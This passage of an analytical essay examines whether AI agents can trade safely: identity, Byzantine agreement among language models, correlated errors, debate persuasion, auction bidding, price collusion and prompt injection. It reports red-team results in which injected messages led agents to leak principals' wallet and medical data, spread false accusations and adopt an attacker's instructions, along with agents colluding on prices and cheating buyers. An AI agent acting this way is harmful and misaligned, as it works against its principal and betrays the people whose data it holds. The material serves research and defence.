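Linking agents to verified principals works better for sellers. A company that ships seals usually has a legal identity already, and a defrauded buyer wants someone to sue. Gong notes that in regulated finance, an agent cannot become a counterparty until someone opens an account, passes anti-money-laundering checks and settles who is liable. Decentralised finance, which runs on public blockchains, lets a software-controlled account trade without these steps.

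A marketplace that verifies who owns each agent can let the pump firm run as many agents as it likes but count them all as one participant. It could also keep the owner's name secret from other traders, but the registry would still know it, and a leak could reveal a firm's buying habits to its rivals.

### The price of a second identity

An open system provably cannot limit one party to one vote without a trusted authority or a scarce resource. Any practical remedy therefore has to make an extra identity cost more than it is worth. The cost and value of an extra identity vary from market to market, and researchers could measure both.

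Researchers studying ERC-8004 could recruit reviewers whose identities they had verified and check how often shared funding correctly identified accounts with the same owner. They could also exclude known exchange accounts and recalculate the results. If the flagged share on Base then fell from 90.6% to 30%, the case for widespread manipulation would be much weaker, but there would still be no evidence that reviewers had bought anything.

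To test a check based on credentials or verified principals, a marketplace could hire testers to obtain second identities by any lawful means, including paying volunteers to register on their behalf. If a second identity cost $50 and could help someone steal $6,000, the check would not protect large orders, however sound its cryptography. The marketplace should also record how many honest applicants fail the check or give up, because the check could make false identities expensive just by making it hard for anyone to join.

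## Do honest agents follow the protocol and fail independently?

Even if a marketplace has solved the identity problem, so that every party has exactly one vote, fault-tolerant agreement still requires that fewer than a third of the voters be Byzantine. A language model that miscounts votes or votes twice is Byzantine even if nobody intended it. In a group of seven, the protocol can tolerate two Byzantine voters, so two attackers leave no room for error by the other five. If each of those five independently makes an error in 5% of decisions, at least one of them will do so in 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, of decisions, and the protocol doesn't guarantee agreement in those cases.

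Even agents that follow the protocol perfectly may vote for the same wrong answer. Whether fault-tolerant agreement works for language models therefore depends on how reliably they follow the protocol and how often they fail together.

### Agreeing on a number

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tests whether groups of language models can settle on a common number. Each honest agent starts with a random whole number between 0 and 50 and has no reason to prefer one number to another. In every round, each agent sends all the others a proposal and a short justification, then votes to stop or continue. The game ends when two-thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The group succeeds if all the honest agents then hold the same number and at least one of them started with it.

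With no hostile agents at all, the groups succeeded in only 41.6% of 600 games.

| Comparison | Success rates without Byzantine agents |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B | 15.8% and 67.4% |
| Groups of 4 and groups of 16 | 46.6% and 33.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, when the prompt warns of possible Byzantine agents and when it does not | 59.1% and 75.4% |

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four Byzantine agents to eight honest ones running Qwen3-14B. The Byzantine agents had to send everyone the same message, which made them weaker than the traitors in the classical theory, but even one made the success rate collapse. Most failed games ran out of rounds. The agents seldom stopped with different numbers or with a number no honest agent had started with, so they lost liveness much more often than safety. A buying group that failed this way would miss its deadline but would not place a bad order.

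The stopping rule explains some of the failures. With four Byzantine agents, the group has 12 members and eight must vote to stop, so all eight honest agents have to vote to stop in the same round. The group is also one member short of the 13 that the classical bound requires for four Byzantine agents. Groups with fewer Byzantine agents met the bound.

Both models are small and belong to one family from 2025. The larger one did much better, so stronger models may do better still, but nobody appears to have published a rerun with a frontier model. The agents also had no protocol to follow, only instructions to see what most agents were proposing and choose a value that would help. When everyone is honest, a one-line rule would produce agreement in a single round: each agent announces its starting number, then adopts the lowest one announced. So the experiment measured how well the models improvise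 a procedure, which is harder than following a written one.

### Ordinary code around the model

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, ran a similar game with an even smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, and then gave part of the task to ordinary software. They used 15 honest agents, which in theory could tolerate up to seven Byzantine ones. In one set of trials, the agents agreed 70% of the time with no Byzantine agents, 10% with two and 30% with four, but the exact rates are unreliable because each setting had only ten trials. With six Byzantine agents, no group agreed, whether the game lasted 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

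The software filter sorts the proposals, discards the B highest and B lowest, where B is the number of Byzantine agents, and passes the rest to the model. Suppose seven agents, two of them Byzantine, propose 5, 20, 21, 22, 23, 24 and 50. The filter discards two from each end and leaves 21, 22 and 23. The surviving numbers always lie within the range of the honest proposals, because the filter removes as many values from each end as there are Byzantine agents.

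With the filter, the groups agreed almost every time. It also worked when Anand and Pappas set it to expect six attackers but there were fewer or none, which is useful because a defender seldom knows the exact number. But the Byzantine agents in these games pushed towards the ends of the range, where the filter is strongest, and Anand and Pappas acknowledge that an attacker proposing numbers inside the honest range could evade it. The classical proof of convergence also assumes a fixed rule for choosing each new proposal. In these games the model chose it, so the proof does not strictly apply.

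Software can take over that step and the rest of the protocol, leaving the model only to give its opinion on whether to order. This seems a good answer to the worry about following the protocol. A stranger's agent that does not run the software counts as Byzantine. But the software will count a mistaken opinion the same way as a correct one.

### Seven voters and one blind spot

Suppose seven agents vote on whether a seller's offer is genuine, and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least four are wrong is

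35 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8³ + 21 × 0.2⁵ × 0.8² + 7 × 0.2⁶ × 0.8 + 0.2⁷ ≈ 3.3%

Now suppose one offer in ten contains a trick that fools every agent. The agents err independently on the other offers, and each agent's overall error rate is still 20%. The majority is then wrong about 10% of the time, and adding voters hardly helps.

| Source of errors | Wrong majority with 7 voters | Wrong majority with 21 voters |
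|---|---|---|
| All independent | 3.3% | 0.1% |
| Half from a shared blind spot | 10.4% | 10.0% |
| All shared | 20% | 20% |

He and Yu (2026) proved in *The Honest Quorum Problem* that if some event makes enough copies of a model endorse the same bad proposal to reach the voting threshold, the risk of a bad decision is at least as high as the probability of that event, however many copies one adds.

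Their example concerns validators, agents that approve changes to a computer system. An operator requests permission for a software account to alter a live system that it could previously only read. Every validator proves its identity, examines the same evidence, signs one vote and replies on time. A quorum approves the change, but it breaks a rule meant to keep parts of the system separate, and an auditor could not detect the problem by checking the signatures.

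He and Yu therefore count such mistakes separately from Byzantine faults. Suppose that, of N validators, at most f are Byzantine. Among the others, at most e wrongly endorse a bad proposal, and at most u fail to give a usable endorsement to a good one. A bad proposal can collect f + e votes, so the threshold q must be higher than f + e. A good one may get only N − f − u votes, so q can't be higher than N − f − u. With N = 7, f = 1, e = 2 and u = 1, the threshold has to be four or five, and only five also rules out two conflicting decisions. If one trick can fool all six non-Byzantine validators, then e = 6 and the threshold would have to be at least eight, but there are only seven validators.

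The limits on e and u hold only with some stated probability, and someone has to estimate them from data. He and Yu also prove that counting votes can't replace this estimation. A good proposal and a bad one could carry the same signatures, so a rule based only on signatures has to treat both the same way.

### Shared errors across models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models choose the same wrong answer, using multiple-choice results for 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. When two models were both wrong on Helm, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42.3% and 12.7%.

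More accurate models agreed on more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures, so there is little reason to expect shared errors to disappear as models improve. Flawed answer keys could explain some of this agreement, because when the key is wrong, good models will agree on the right answer and be marked wrong together.

These figures cannot be used directly in the voting calculation, because a vote also depends on how often two models are wrong at the same time. The figures measure only how often the models agree when both are wrong, which they always do on a yes-or-no question.

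The same study also simulated hiring, which is closer to a group decision. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a randomly chosen model. With 20 firms, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews if the rankings were unrelated, but about 20% got none with the models' rankings. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so their rejections weren't necessarily errors. Still, if one purchasing agent wrongly distrusts an honest seal maker, most of the others might too.

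### Persuasion in group debate

Agents that talk before they vote can lose whatever independence they had. In *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024) ran debates among three copies of the same model. The agents answered a question, read one another's reasoning and revised their answers, and the group's answer was the majority answer after three rounds. When one agent was told to argue for a wrong answer, the group's accuracy fell by 10% to almost 40%.

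Reid and colleagues write that one persuasive adversary can lower a group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points and move more than 30% of the group towards a false answer. They credit these figures to a paper that Kraidia and colleagues published in *Scientific Reports* in April 2026. Amayuelas and colleagues had reported almost the same range for accuracy two years earlier.

A drop of this size can occur without persuasion. If three independent voters are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 89.6% of the time. If one of them instead always votes for a wrong answer, the majority is right only when both of the others are, which happens 64% of the time, a drop of about 26 percentage points.

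The change between the first and last rounds isolates persuasion better, because the adversary votes in both. By that measure, GPT-3.5 lost 20 to 30 points on each of four tests. GPT-4o ranged from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 9, and its agents agreed with the adversary less as the debate went on. Both models are old, and the gap between them suggests that a single range for all language models is misleading. Extra rounds did not help the weaker models, because agents that had switched to the wrong answer did not switch back. Warning the agents about a possible adversary helped some models but not others.

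Debate can also spread errors when nobody is trying to deceive. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) compared debates among three copies of a model with a control in which each copy reconsidered its own answer the same number of times without seeing the others'. The experiments used three small open models and 2,400 questions. Debate was more accurate than a simple majority vote by about one percentage point for two of the models and by less for the third. The share of questions on which all three agents agreed on a wrong answer was 3.1 to 7.4 points higher with debate than in the control. In longer debates, the three agents' answers became roughly equivalent to one independent opinion.

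Batra and colleagues also interrupted agents that were about to change their answers. In the Qwen model, 65% of those that had just read the others' messages had settled on the new answer before writing any reasoning, compared with 22% in the control. Statements about a sender's track record swayed all three models more than professional titles did. On an open market, a fraudster can claim a good record or buy reviews to support one.

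The most persuasive agent need not be the most accurate. *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis* describes three different models debating photographs of plants. Grok-4.20 was among the least accurate and changed its verdict in only 1.3% of cases, yet Qwen-VL cited Grok's reasoning 324 times when changing a verdict.

### Blind votes, mixed models and outside checks

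The easiest remedy for persuasion is a blind vote. Reid and colleagues recommend hiding the other agents' answers while each agent forms its first opinion, which ordinary software can enforce. Skipping debate loses little, since debate added little accuracy in the experiments by Batra and colleagues. However, agents that vote blind can still make the same mistake if they share a weakness.

Using models from several companies should make agents' errors less correlated, though perhaps not by much. In the data that Kim and colleagues analysed, sharing a developer raised agreement on errors by only 6.6 points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2.2 on Helm, so choosing different developers removes only a small part of that agreement. Software engineers met the same problem long ago. An experiment by Knight and Leveson, cited by He and Yu, showed that separately produced versions of a program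 can fail together.

Weaker models share fewer errors, but they make more errors overall. Seven fully independent voters that are each wrong 30% of the time produce a wrong majority 12.6% of the time, which is slightly worse than the 10.4% for the voters that were each wrong 20% of the time and shared a blind spot.

Reid and colleagues also describe a case in which a mixed group did not catch an error. In the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts in mid-2025. When o3 asked for the list, Claude Sonnet created an empty, suitably named file, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it over four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no such list.

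Opening the file would have exposed the mistake, and a check like this can catch mistakes that more votes cannot. He and Yu prove that agreement alone cannot guarantee that a group's decisions are valid. The group also needs something else, such as a test that always gives the right answer, a trusted verifier, independent evidence or a justified limit on how many members can be wrong together. In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean can serve as the test. The pump firm could measure a sample seal or ask the courier for its own record of a delivery.

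When no such test exists, the checker is often another language model, which may make the same errors as the model it checks. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked wrong answers as correct when they would have made the same mistakes. *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025) found that small open models arguing for false claims led judges from the same model family to choose the wrong side with high confidence. Lee and colleagues proposed that each agent score the others' answers itself, so that a hostile agent gains nothing by claiming high confidence. The scoring model can still accept errors that it is prone to make.

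### Measuring slips and joint failures

A rerun of the number game with current frontier models would show whether the failures to finish persist. It should include three versions: the agents improvise, the agents follow a written protocol, or software runs the protocol and the models only supply opinions. If frontier models made almost no slips in the second version, it would be safe to assume that honest agents follow the protocol, even without software to run it. If they did slip, the third version would show how much the software helps.

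Independence is harder to test, because how often pairs of models fail together does not determine how often a whole group does. Suppose three validators are each wrong half the time, and any two are wrong together a quarter of the time, as independent validators would be. All three could still be wrong together a quarter of the time, or never. Researchers would have to give a whole group the same decisions and count how often enough members endorse the same bad proposal to pass it.

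Rare joint failures take many trials to rule out. To be 95% confident that a group passes fewer than one bad proposal in 1,000, a tester would need to see the group reject about 3,000 bad proposals in a row. The proposals should also come from people trying to fool the group. According to He and Yu, an average over ordinary tasks can mislead when an adversary knows which models are voting and chooses the task accordingly. A fraudster who finds one offer that fools all seven agents can send it to every buyer that uses them.

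## Do AI agents respond to incentives as the theory assumes?

A payment rule can make honesty the best choice only for participants that know what they want, compare their options and pick the best one. An AI agent can fail at any of these steps. Unlike a bidder acting for itself, it also has to work out what its principal wants.

### A simulated market with agents on both sides

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft to see how well agents shop. Assistant agents act for customers who want a Mexican meal or a contractor, and service agents act for the businesses. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. A purchase goes as follows:

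1. The assistant receives a request, such as crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. It searches a catalogue that returns names and short descriptions.
2. It writes to some of the businesses to ask about prices and amenities.
3. A business's agent replies and may send an order proposal with items and a price.
4. The assistant accepts a proposal by paying for it.

The customer's gain from a purchase is

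utility = value × fit − price

where fit is 1 if the purchase includes every item and amenity requested, and 0 otherwise. The researchers set the value at twice the average price of the items. If a meal costs $15 on average, a customer who pays $14 for the right one gains $16, and a customer who pays $14 at a restaurant without live music loses $14. Consumer welfare is the sum over all completed purchases.

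The strongest models, including GPT-4.1, came close to the highest possible welfare with ideal search, which gave each assistant the three best matches. With realistic search, assistants had to write their own queries and page through the results. The commercial models still did better than choosing at random among businesses that had the right items, or choosing the cheapest of those businesses without checking amenities.

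When the number of search results in the restaurant market rose from three to 100, welfare fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted more than 100, but its welfare score still fell from 1,700 to 1,350, according to Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, a summary of the study.

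### The first offer and the race to reply

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether the order in which proposals arrive affects which one an agent chooses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first of three proposals 93.3% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 86.7% and GPT-4o every time. The paper reports that replying first gives a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The bias was weakest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors. It chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a 4.5-fold advantage.

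These percentages are all multiples of one-fifteenth, so they may come from as few as 15 purchases per model. That is enough to show a strong bias but not to rank the models. The percentages also don't show how much harm the bias did. A related test of list position used identical businesses, and if the three proposals were equally good, accepting the first did no harm. The welfare results suggest that accepting the first proposal does do harm in a fuller market. Bansal and colleagues think longer search lists lead assistants to contact more unsuitable businesses, so a poor proposal is more likely to arrive first.

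If buyers take the first offer, sellers have little reason to compete on price. Suppose a purchasing agent needs 400 seals and accepts the first quote within its budget 90% of the time. One seller can supply seals for $10 each and always replies first. At $14 a seal, its expected profit is 0.9 × 400 × $4 = $1,440. At $11, it would earn only $400 even if it always won the order, so it would do better to spend money on a faster server than to cut its price.

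The reverse second-price auction also loses its guarantee when the buyer's agent stops at the first quote instead of comparing them all. The agent never learns the second-lowest quote, which should set the price, and a seller that honestly quoted its cost would make no profit.

No one seems to have published a rerun of this market with 2026 models, but related work suggests that the problem persists. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) found that AI shoppers still strongly favour whatever comes first. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of booking agents, treats a model's choices as evidence of its preferences about price or quality only if the model avoids the first-proposal effect.

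Training may help agents respond to incentives as the theory assumes. In an example from *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), a seller's agent receives opening bids between $9.00 and $10.50 from three buyers. Before training, the agent negotiates only with the highest bidder, who would pay at most $25.40, and never discovers that another buyer would pay up to $40.11. After reinforcement learning, it quotes its list price of $34.99 to all three and watches how each responds.

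### False claims and hidden instructions

Businesses in the simulated market could also put manipulative text in their descriptions. Some falsely claimed that they had won awards, that they had 50,000 satisfied customers, or that rival restaurants had caused food poisoning. Others used prompt injection, either a basic instruction to choose the business or a stronger version disguised as an emergency alert about its competitors.

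| Model | False awards, popularity or scares | Basic injection | Strong injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | Little effect | Diverted about half the payments in the restaurant market |
| GPT-4o | Some effect | Diverted all payments | Diverted all payments |
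| GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B | False awards and popularity attracted payments | Diverted all payments | Diverted all payments |

Qwen3-14B completed too few purchases to judge. Sonnet 4.5 resisted every manipulation but nearly always accepted the first proposal, so a model that is hard to deceive may still choose carelessly among offers.

Newer models are still susceptible to persuasion. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026), adding claims such as "Sold 50k+ units" to shopping listings reduced accuracy by 18.5% to 24.5% across all the models tested. Sellers may also discover such tricks on their own. *Toolflation* (2026) let seller agents rewrite descriptions of software tools over 19 rounds, while buyers running Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol chose among them. It reports that the sellers spontaneously tailored their text to AI readers, which distorted the market.

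### Bidding in auctions

In a second-price auction, a bidder's best strategy is simply to bid what the item is worth to it. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) tested whether language models do this in *Engineering Simplicity*, using auctions with three bidders who each received a private value between $0 and $49. Four older models bid below their value on average, by $0.50 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, $1.60 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, $3.30 for GPT-4o and $5.30 for Gemma 3. The most common strategy in their written plans was to bid just below their value to keep a profit margin. That makes sense when winners pay their own bids, but in a second-price auction the winner pays the second-highest bid, so bidding lower reduces the chance of winning without reducing the price.

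Changing the auction format helped. In an ascending clock auction, the price rises step by step and each bidder decides whether to stay in. The winner and price should be the same as with sealed bids, but each bidder only has to compare the current price with what the item is worth to it. Gemma's average error fell from $5.30 to $0.30 in this format. Telling the older models that a bid determines whether they win, not what they pay, also improved their sealed bids.

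Newer models did far better. GPT-5 bid its exact value, and so did Claude Sonnet 5 under the standard rules. But Sonnet 5's average error rose to $8.70 when the rules were reworded to describe the payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids. In 145 plans, it had correctly derived the best bid for a first-price auction instead, which is two-thirds of one's value with three bidders. The rewording did not affect GPT-5. An auctioneer with a sound payment rule can therefore still get false bids because of how the instructions are worded.

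The wording of a principal's instructions can do similar damage. When Zhu and colleagues told the older models to be risk-averse, the average underbid rose from $2.67 to $4.71, although a risk-averse bidder has no reason to underbid in this auction. A manager who tells the purchasing agent to "play it safe" could cause the agent to lose auctions it should win.

Traders need more judgement in markets where both buyers and sellers make offers. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeats, with AI agents, a 1962 experiment in which human traders who knew only their own price limits soon settled near the price that balances supply and demand. With 11 buyers and 11 sellers, that price was $2.00, and there should have been six trades a round. GPT-5.4 agents averaged between 2.2 and 3.8 trades a round because they kept improving their offers by a cent when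 they could have closed a deal. In the last round, they achieved 67% of the possible gains from trade. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini achieved 91%, so a more capable model does not always make a market more efficient.

### High prices without an agreement

Sellers' agents can also respond to incentives so well that competition fails to keep prices down. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two language models set prices for competing firms over many periods. They told each model to maximise long-term profit and did not mention cooperation. Each model received past prices but could not communicate with the other, and was not told that its rival was a computer. The models quickly reached prices well above the competitive level. The paper's August 2026 revision reports the same pattern with GPT-5.2, and a similar one in first-price auctions.

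Firms can make more money by keeping prices high than by undercutting each other. Suppose two firms sell identical seals that cost them $10 each, and buyers want 400 a month from whichever is cheaper. If both charge $15 and share the orders equally, each makes a profit of $1,000 a month. One could charge $14.99 and make $1,996 in a month, but if its rival then cut its price to $10, neither would make a profit afterwards. Sharing the orders for two months would earn each firm $2,000, which is more than it could make by undercutting.

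Fish and colleagues found this concern about price wars in the agents' written reasoning and tested whether it affected the prices the agents set. They rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's reasoning with a passage about avoiding a price war, and the agent then set substantially higher prices. Repeating in the instructions that the agent should focus on long-term profit produced profits close to a monopolist's, while mentioning that a lower price could sell more units led to lower prices, though still above the competitive level.

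How a firm connects a model to the market can decide whether prices stay high. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied two sellers of identical goods. Agents that saw the full history of both sellers' prices and set a new price every period could keep prices high. Agents that saw summaries of their own profits and chose a probability for each possible price, updating these probabilities every 25 periods, competed prices down towards cost. When the two agents had different designs, one sometimes held a high price while the other learned to charge slightly less, and both prices stayed above cost. A regulator who examined only the prompt and the model could therefore miss the cause of high prices.

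Struski and colleagues caution against treating every high price as collusion, because their traders also missed the competitive price by trading poorly. Poor trading does not as easily explain the results of the experiment in which Fish and colleagues replaced the agents' reasoning. Those results do not contradict mechanism design, because a proof about a single auction does not cover sellers who expect to compete again.

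### Stronger and weaker bargainers

The best evidence from trade in real goods comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each employee received $100 to spend. Their agents then posted offers and haggled on Slack without consulting anyone, and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees exchanged the goods in person.

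Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel and carried out the deals from only one run, in which every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. In two of the others, each person had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the average price was $20.05. One broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did, with the same buyer and seller.

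The people with weaker agents did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06, and people with Opus rated theirs 4.05. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices. If the purchasing agent overpaid by the same proportion on a $6,000 order, the firm would lose more than $700 and might never find out. If customers can't tell that they are losing money, competition puts little pressure on the makers of poor agents.

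The traders described above were colleagues with little reason to cheat one another. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), GPT-5.1 agents played sellers who knew more than their customers about what the customers needed. Over 16 rounds, self-interested sellers profited, while the customers' agents ended up worse off than if they had stayed out of the market. Mechanism designers usually assume that participants will at least leave a market where they are losing.

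A well-designed auction could narrow such gaps. Haggling favors the better negotiator, but in a second-price auction a weak agent that bids its true value does as well as a strong one.

### Mistakes, loopholes and hijacked agents

A purchasing agent that pays $14 for a seal when another seller offers $11 may have failed in one of three ways, each with its own remedy:

- It errs about its principal's interest. In Anthropic's market, an agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. Larger rewards or fines do not help an agent that misjudges what it is being rewarded for, but simpler choices and better instructions may.
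- It pursues that interest in ways the rules did not foresee, as colluding sellers do. This agent does respond to incentives, so better rules can change its behaviour.
- It has been turned against its principal, like the GPT-4o assistants that paid whoever hijacked them. A fine on the firm would not deter the attacker, who does not pay it.

*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it is to predict which agents will exploit loopholes. It simulated a second-hand market with 100 agents and tested five models, each controlling 20 of the agents for a week. The ordinary instructions told agents to be truthful, but every model sometimes promised the same item to more than one buyer. Sales targets and deadlines raised the number of these attempts from 71 to 107, although the instructions never asked agents to break the rules.

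The researchers then told the agents to exploit other traders. The share of GPT-5.4's agreed sales that went through with a missing item or an overstated condition rose from 13.9% to 55.5%. For GPT-5.5, it rose only from 13.1% to 16.2%. To predict how often an agent will cheat, a market designer would therefore need to know which model a dishonest principal uses, as well as what the principal stands to gain.

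Instructions to cheat raised average weekly earnings across the five models from $20 to $33 per agent, mostly through sales of items the sellers never had. Wang and colleagues then recalculated earnings, cancelling any sale in which the buyer's inspection would have revealed the problem. The averages fell to $17.65 without the instructions and $18.18 with them, so reliable inspection would remove nearly all of the gain. But the researchers applied this check to the records afterwards, so the experiment does not show whether the agents would have cheated less if they had expected inspection.

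### Letting the mechanism compare offers

A defender of mechanism design can reply that ordinary software could compare the offers instead of the purchasing agent. The software could collect quotes until a deadline, discard any that fail the specification and choose the cheapest. Arrival order would then not matter, just as it doesn't matter within a batch of orders that a market clears together. Bansal and colleagues calculated their best possible outcome the same way, by taking the cheapest business that met every requirement.

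A simple auction may be enough to assign work among AI agents. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) analyses a market in which agents bid for the right to answer a user's request. The highest bidder pays its bid and receives a reward that depends on the quality of its answer. In simulations, this auction often lost much less welfare than the theoretical worst case. The theoretical guarantees improve when the competing models are similar in ability.

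This reply works well against first-offer bias. It is weaker against the other failures, because software can compare only what it receives. Someone must still enter the firm's requirements, and an agent that misunderstands the firm will enter the wrong ones. The software also needs a measure of quality that sellers cannot fake. Sellers that collude can all submit high quotes before the deadline, and the software will then pick the lowest of those.

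### Testing the response to incentives

A rerun of Microsoft's market with current models should make some later proposals clearly better than the first and measure how much money customers lose. It should compare agents that choose freely, agents that must wait for a deadline, and software that ranks the offers. If current models chose a later offer whenever it was 10% cheaper, designers could again assume that buyers compare offers. The test should also run for many rounds, because Bansal and colleagues studied sellers that did not learn from past sales. If sellers began to respond faster without changing their prices, that would be evidence for the predicted race for speed.

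Researchers could test the theory more directly in the market for second-hand goods. They could tell agents to earn as much as possible, announce a deposit and the chance of inspection, and vary the size of the deposit. With the figures from the earlier deposit example, cheating stops being profitable at $400. If the agents cheated at $300 and stopped at $500, they would be responding to incentives as the theory assumes. If they cheated equally often at both amounts, or never cheated, the deposit would not explain their behaviour. The researchers should repeat the test with the rules worded differently, since one rewording was enough to spoil Sonnet 5's bids.

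## Can an agent read a stranger's message without being taken over by it?

The rewording that spoiled Sonnet 5's bids was part of an experiment and wasn't hostile, but a hostile counterparty can word a message to make an agent work for it instead of for the agent's principal. This attack, called prompt injection, can work because a language model receives its principal's instructions and a stranger's message in the same form, as text.

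Messages that take over agents are a problem for all five approaches. A message can take over an agent after a gatekeeper has vetted it. Fines fall on the agent's owner rather than the attacker, and deposits can even help an attacker. A competitor could take over an honest seller's agent and make it break a contract, and the seller would lose its $400 deposit. Spending caps and fixed plans such as CaMeL's hold up better because ordinary software enforces them, but a firm can impose them only on its own agents. Agreement protocols are especially vulnerable because their guarantees depend on how many members are bad, and a message can change that number.

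### One hostile agent among ten

Suppose the buying group grows to ten firms. It can now tolerate three Byzantine members, because 10 = 3 × 3 + 1, and a decision needs seven votes. Only one member's agent is hostile, which is within that limit. But if that agent's messages take over three others, the group has four Byzantine members, one more than it can tolerate.

Four dishonest agents out of ten can break both kinds of guarantee. If three of the six honest agents favour ordering and three favour waiting, the four can send "order" votes to the first group and "wait" votes to the second. Each group then counts seven votes for its choice and acts on it. The four can also refuse to vote, which leaves six votes, too few for a decision.

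The classical bound holds regardless of which three members are Byzantine or when they became so, as long as the total stays at three. That is a reasonable assumption for Castro and Liskov's file servers, because a user's message does not normally cause a server to start sending false information. A message can do this to a language model, so the number of Byzantine members can grow while the protocol runs.

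Software that casts and counts the votes would stop a converted model from voting both ways. But if four models gave false opinions in favour of a bad order, only three honest models would have to make the same mistake for the order to reach seven votes.

An attacker can break the bound without joining the group. All ten agents read the seller's offer before they vote, so a seller can do this with an offer that takes over four of them.

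### Microsoft's network of agents

Microsoft tested how far such takeovers can spread on a live internal platform with more than 100 agents (*Red-teaming a network of agents*, Microsoft Research, April 2026). The agents ran GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and several versions of GPT-5, and each acted for a human principal. A timer activated them every few minutes. They posted in a public forum, sent private messages, scheduled meetings, paid one another and traded goods, and had been interacting for weeks before the test.

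The platform had some safeguards. Agents could vote one another's posts up or down, and an agent with a low score lost access to some tools. Agents also had to wait 30 minutes between posts, and the platform limited how often they could use tools. The researchers then tested four attacks.

In the first test, one agent received a message asking it to disclose its principal's private wallet data and pass the request on. The message reached all six agents in the test group, and each one disclosed the data, chose the next recipient itself and forwarded the request. After six hops the message returned to the first agent, and it kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. By then they had made over 100 model calls, which their principals paid for.

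The second attack was a false accusation. The attacker got one agent to post that another was behaving suspiciously, then nudged a few more to support the post. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, including 108 from the agent that wrote it. Other agents invented their own evidence. One agent called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" and received more downvotes than upvotes, so the reputation system, which was meant to restrain bad agents, penalised a sceptic. The attacker never posted anything itself, so its own reputation was not at risk.

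For the third attack, the researchers registered three accounts with official-sounding names and had each contact the same agents about an invented audit. The three accounts vouched for one another, so an agent that tried to check the story was just asking the attacker again. This small Sybil attack worked on many agents. One replied with the names of five agents it had been messaging, a summary of each conversation, and timestamps. Another added text from the attacker to its own standing instructions. Restarting that agent would not necessarily fix it, because the attacker's text would still be in those instructions.

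In the fourth case, the attacker wanted medical and other personal details that one agent held for its principal. The attacker gave a second agent a harmless-sounding reason to ask for them, and never contacted the first agent itself. The second agent wrote its own, friendlier questions. Over five messages it obtained the principal's disability accommodation, medical schedule, preferred pharmacy and emergency contact, and it passed them all to the attacker.

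Although the attacker got the data, it is hard to say whether the intermediary was Byzantine. The intermediary broke no protocol and may have had no way to know that it was doing anything except helping a colleague. By the usual definition, it could count as an honest agent that was mistaken.

### Agents that refused, and a norm that spread

Some agents resisted. One told the three auditors that "a chorus is not a credential". Another began posting regular warnings about suspicious content, although its instructions contained only a general line about protecting its principal's private data.

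A third agent wrote a manifesto on privacy that became one of the forum's top posts. Other agents later repeated its language when they refused attacks that had worked before, and new agents picked up the norm before anyone had attacked them. Microsoft Research describes these as early signs of defence and considers the wider problem open.

The norm spread much as the false accusation did, through a popular post that led other agents to change their behaviour. A network that adopts good advice this readily could also adopt bad advice, such as an instruction to trust a certain auditor. It's also unclear how much the manifesto contributed, because the agents had already been through several attacks and there was no network without the manifesto to compare them with.

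The study also does not give success rates for each model, so readers cannot tell whether the GPT-5 agents resisted better than those running GPT-4o, which was already an old model. "Many" agents complied with the fake auditors, but the study does not give the number approached. The self-spreading message reached all six agents in a test group of only six. The results show that these failures can happen on a platform with ordinary safeguards, but they are a poor guide to how often the failures occur.

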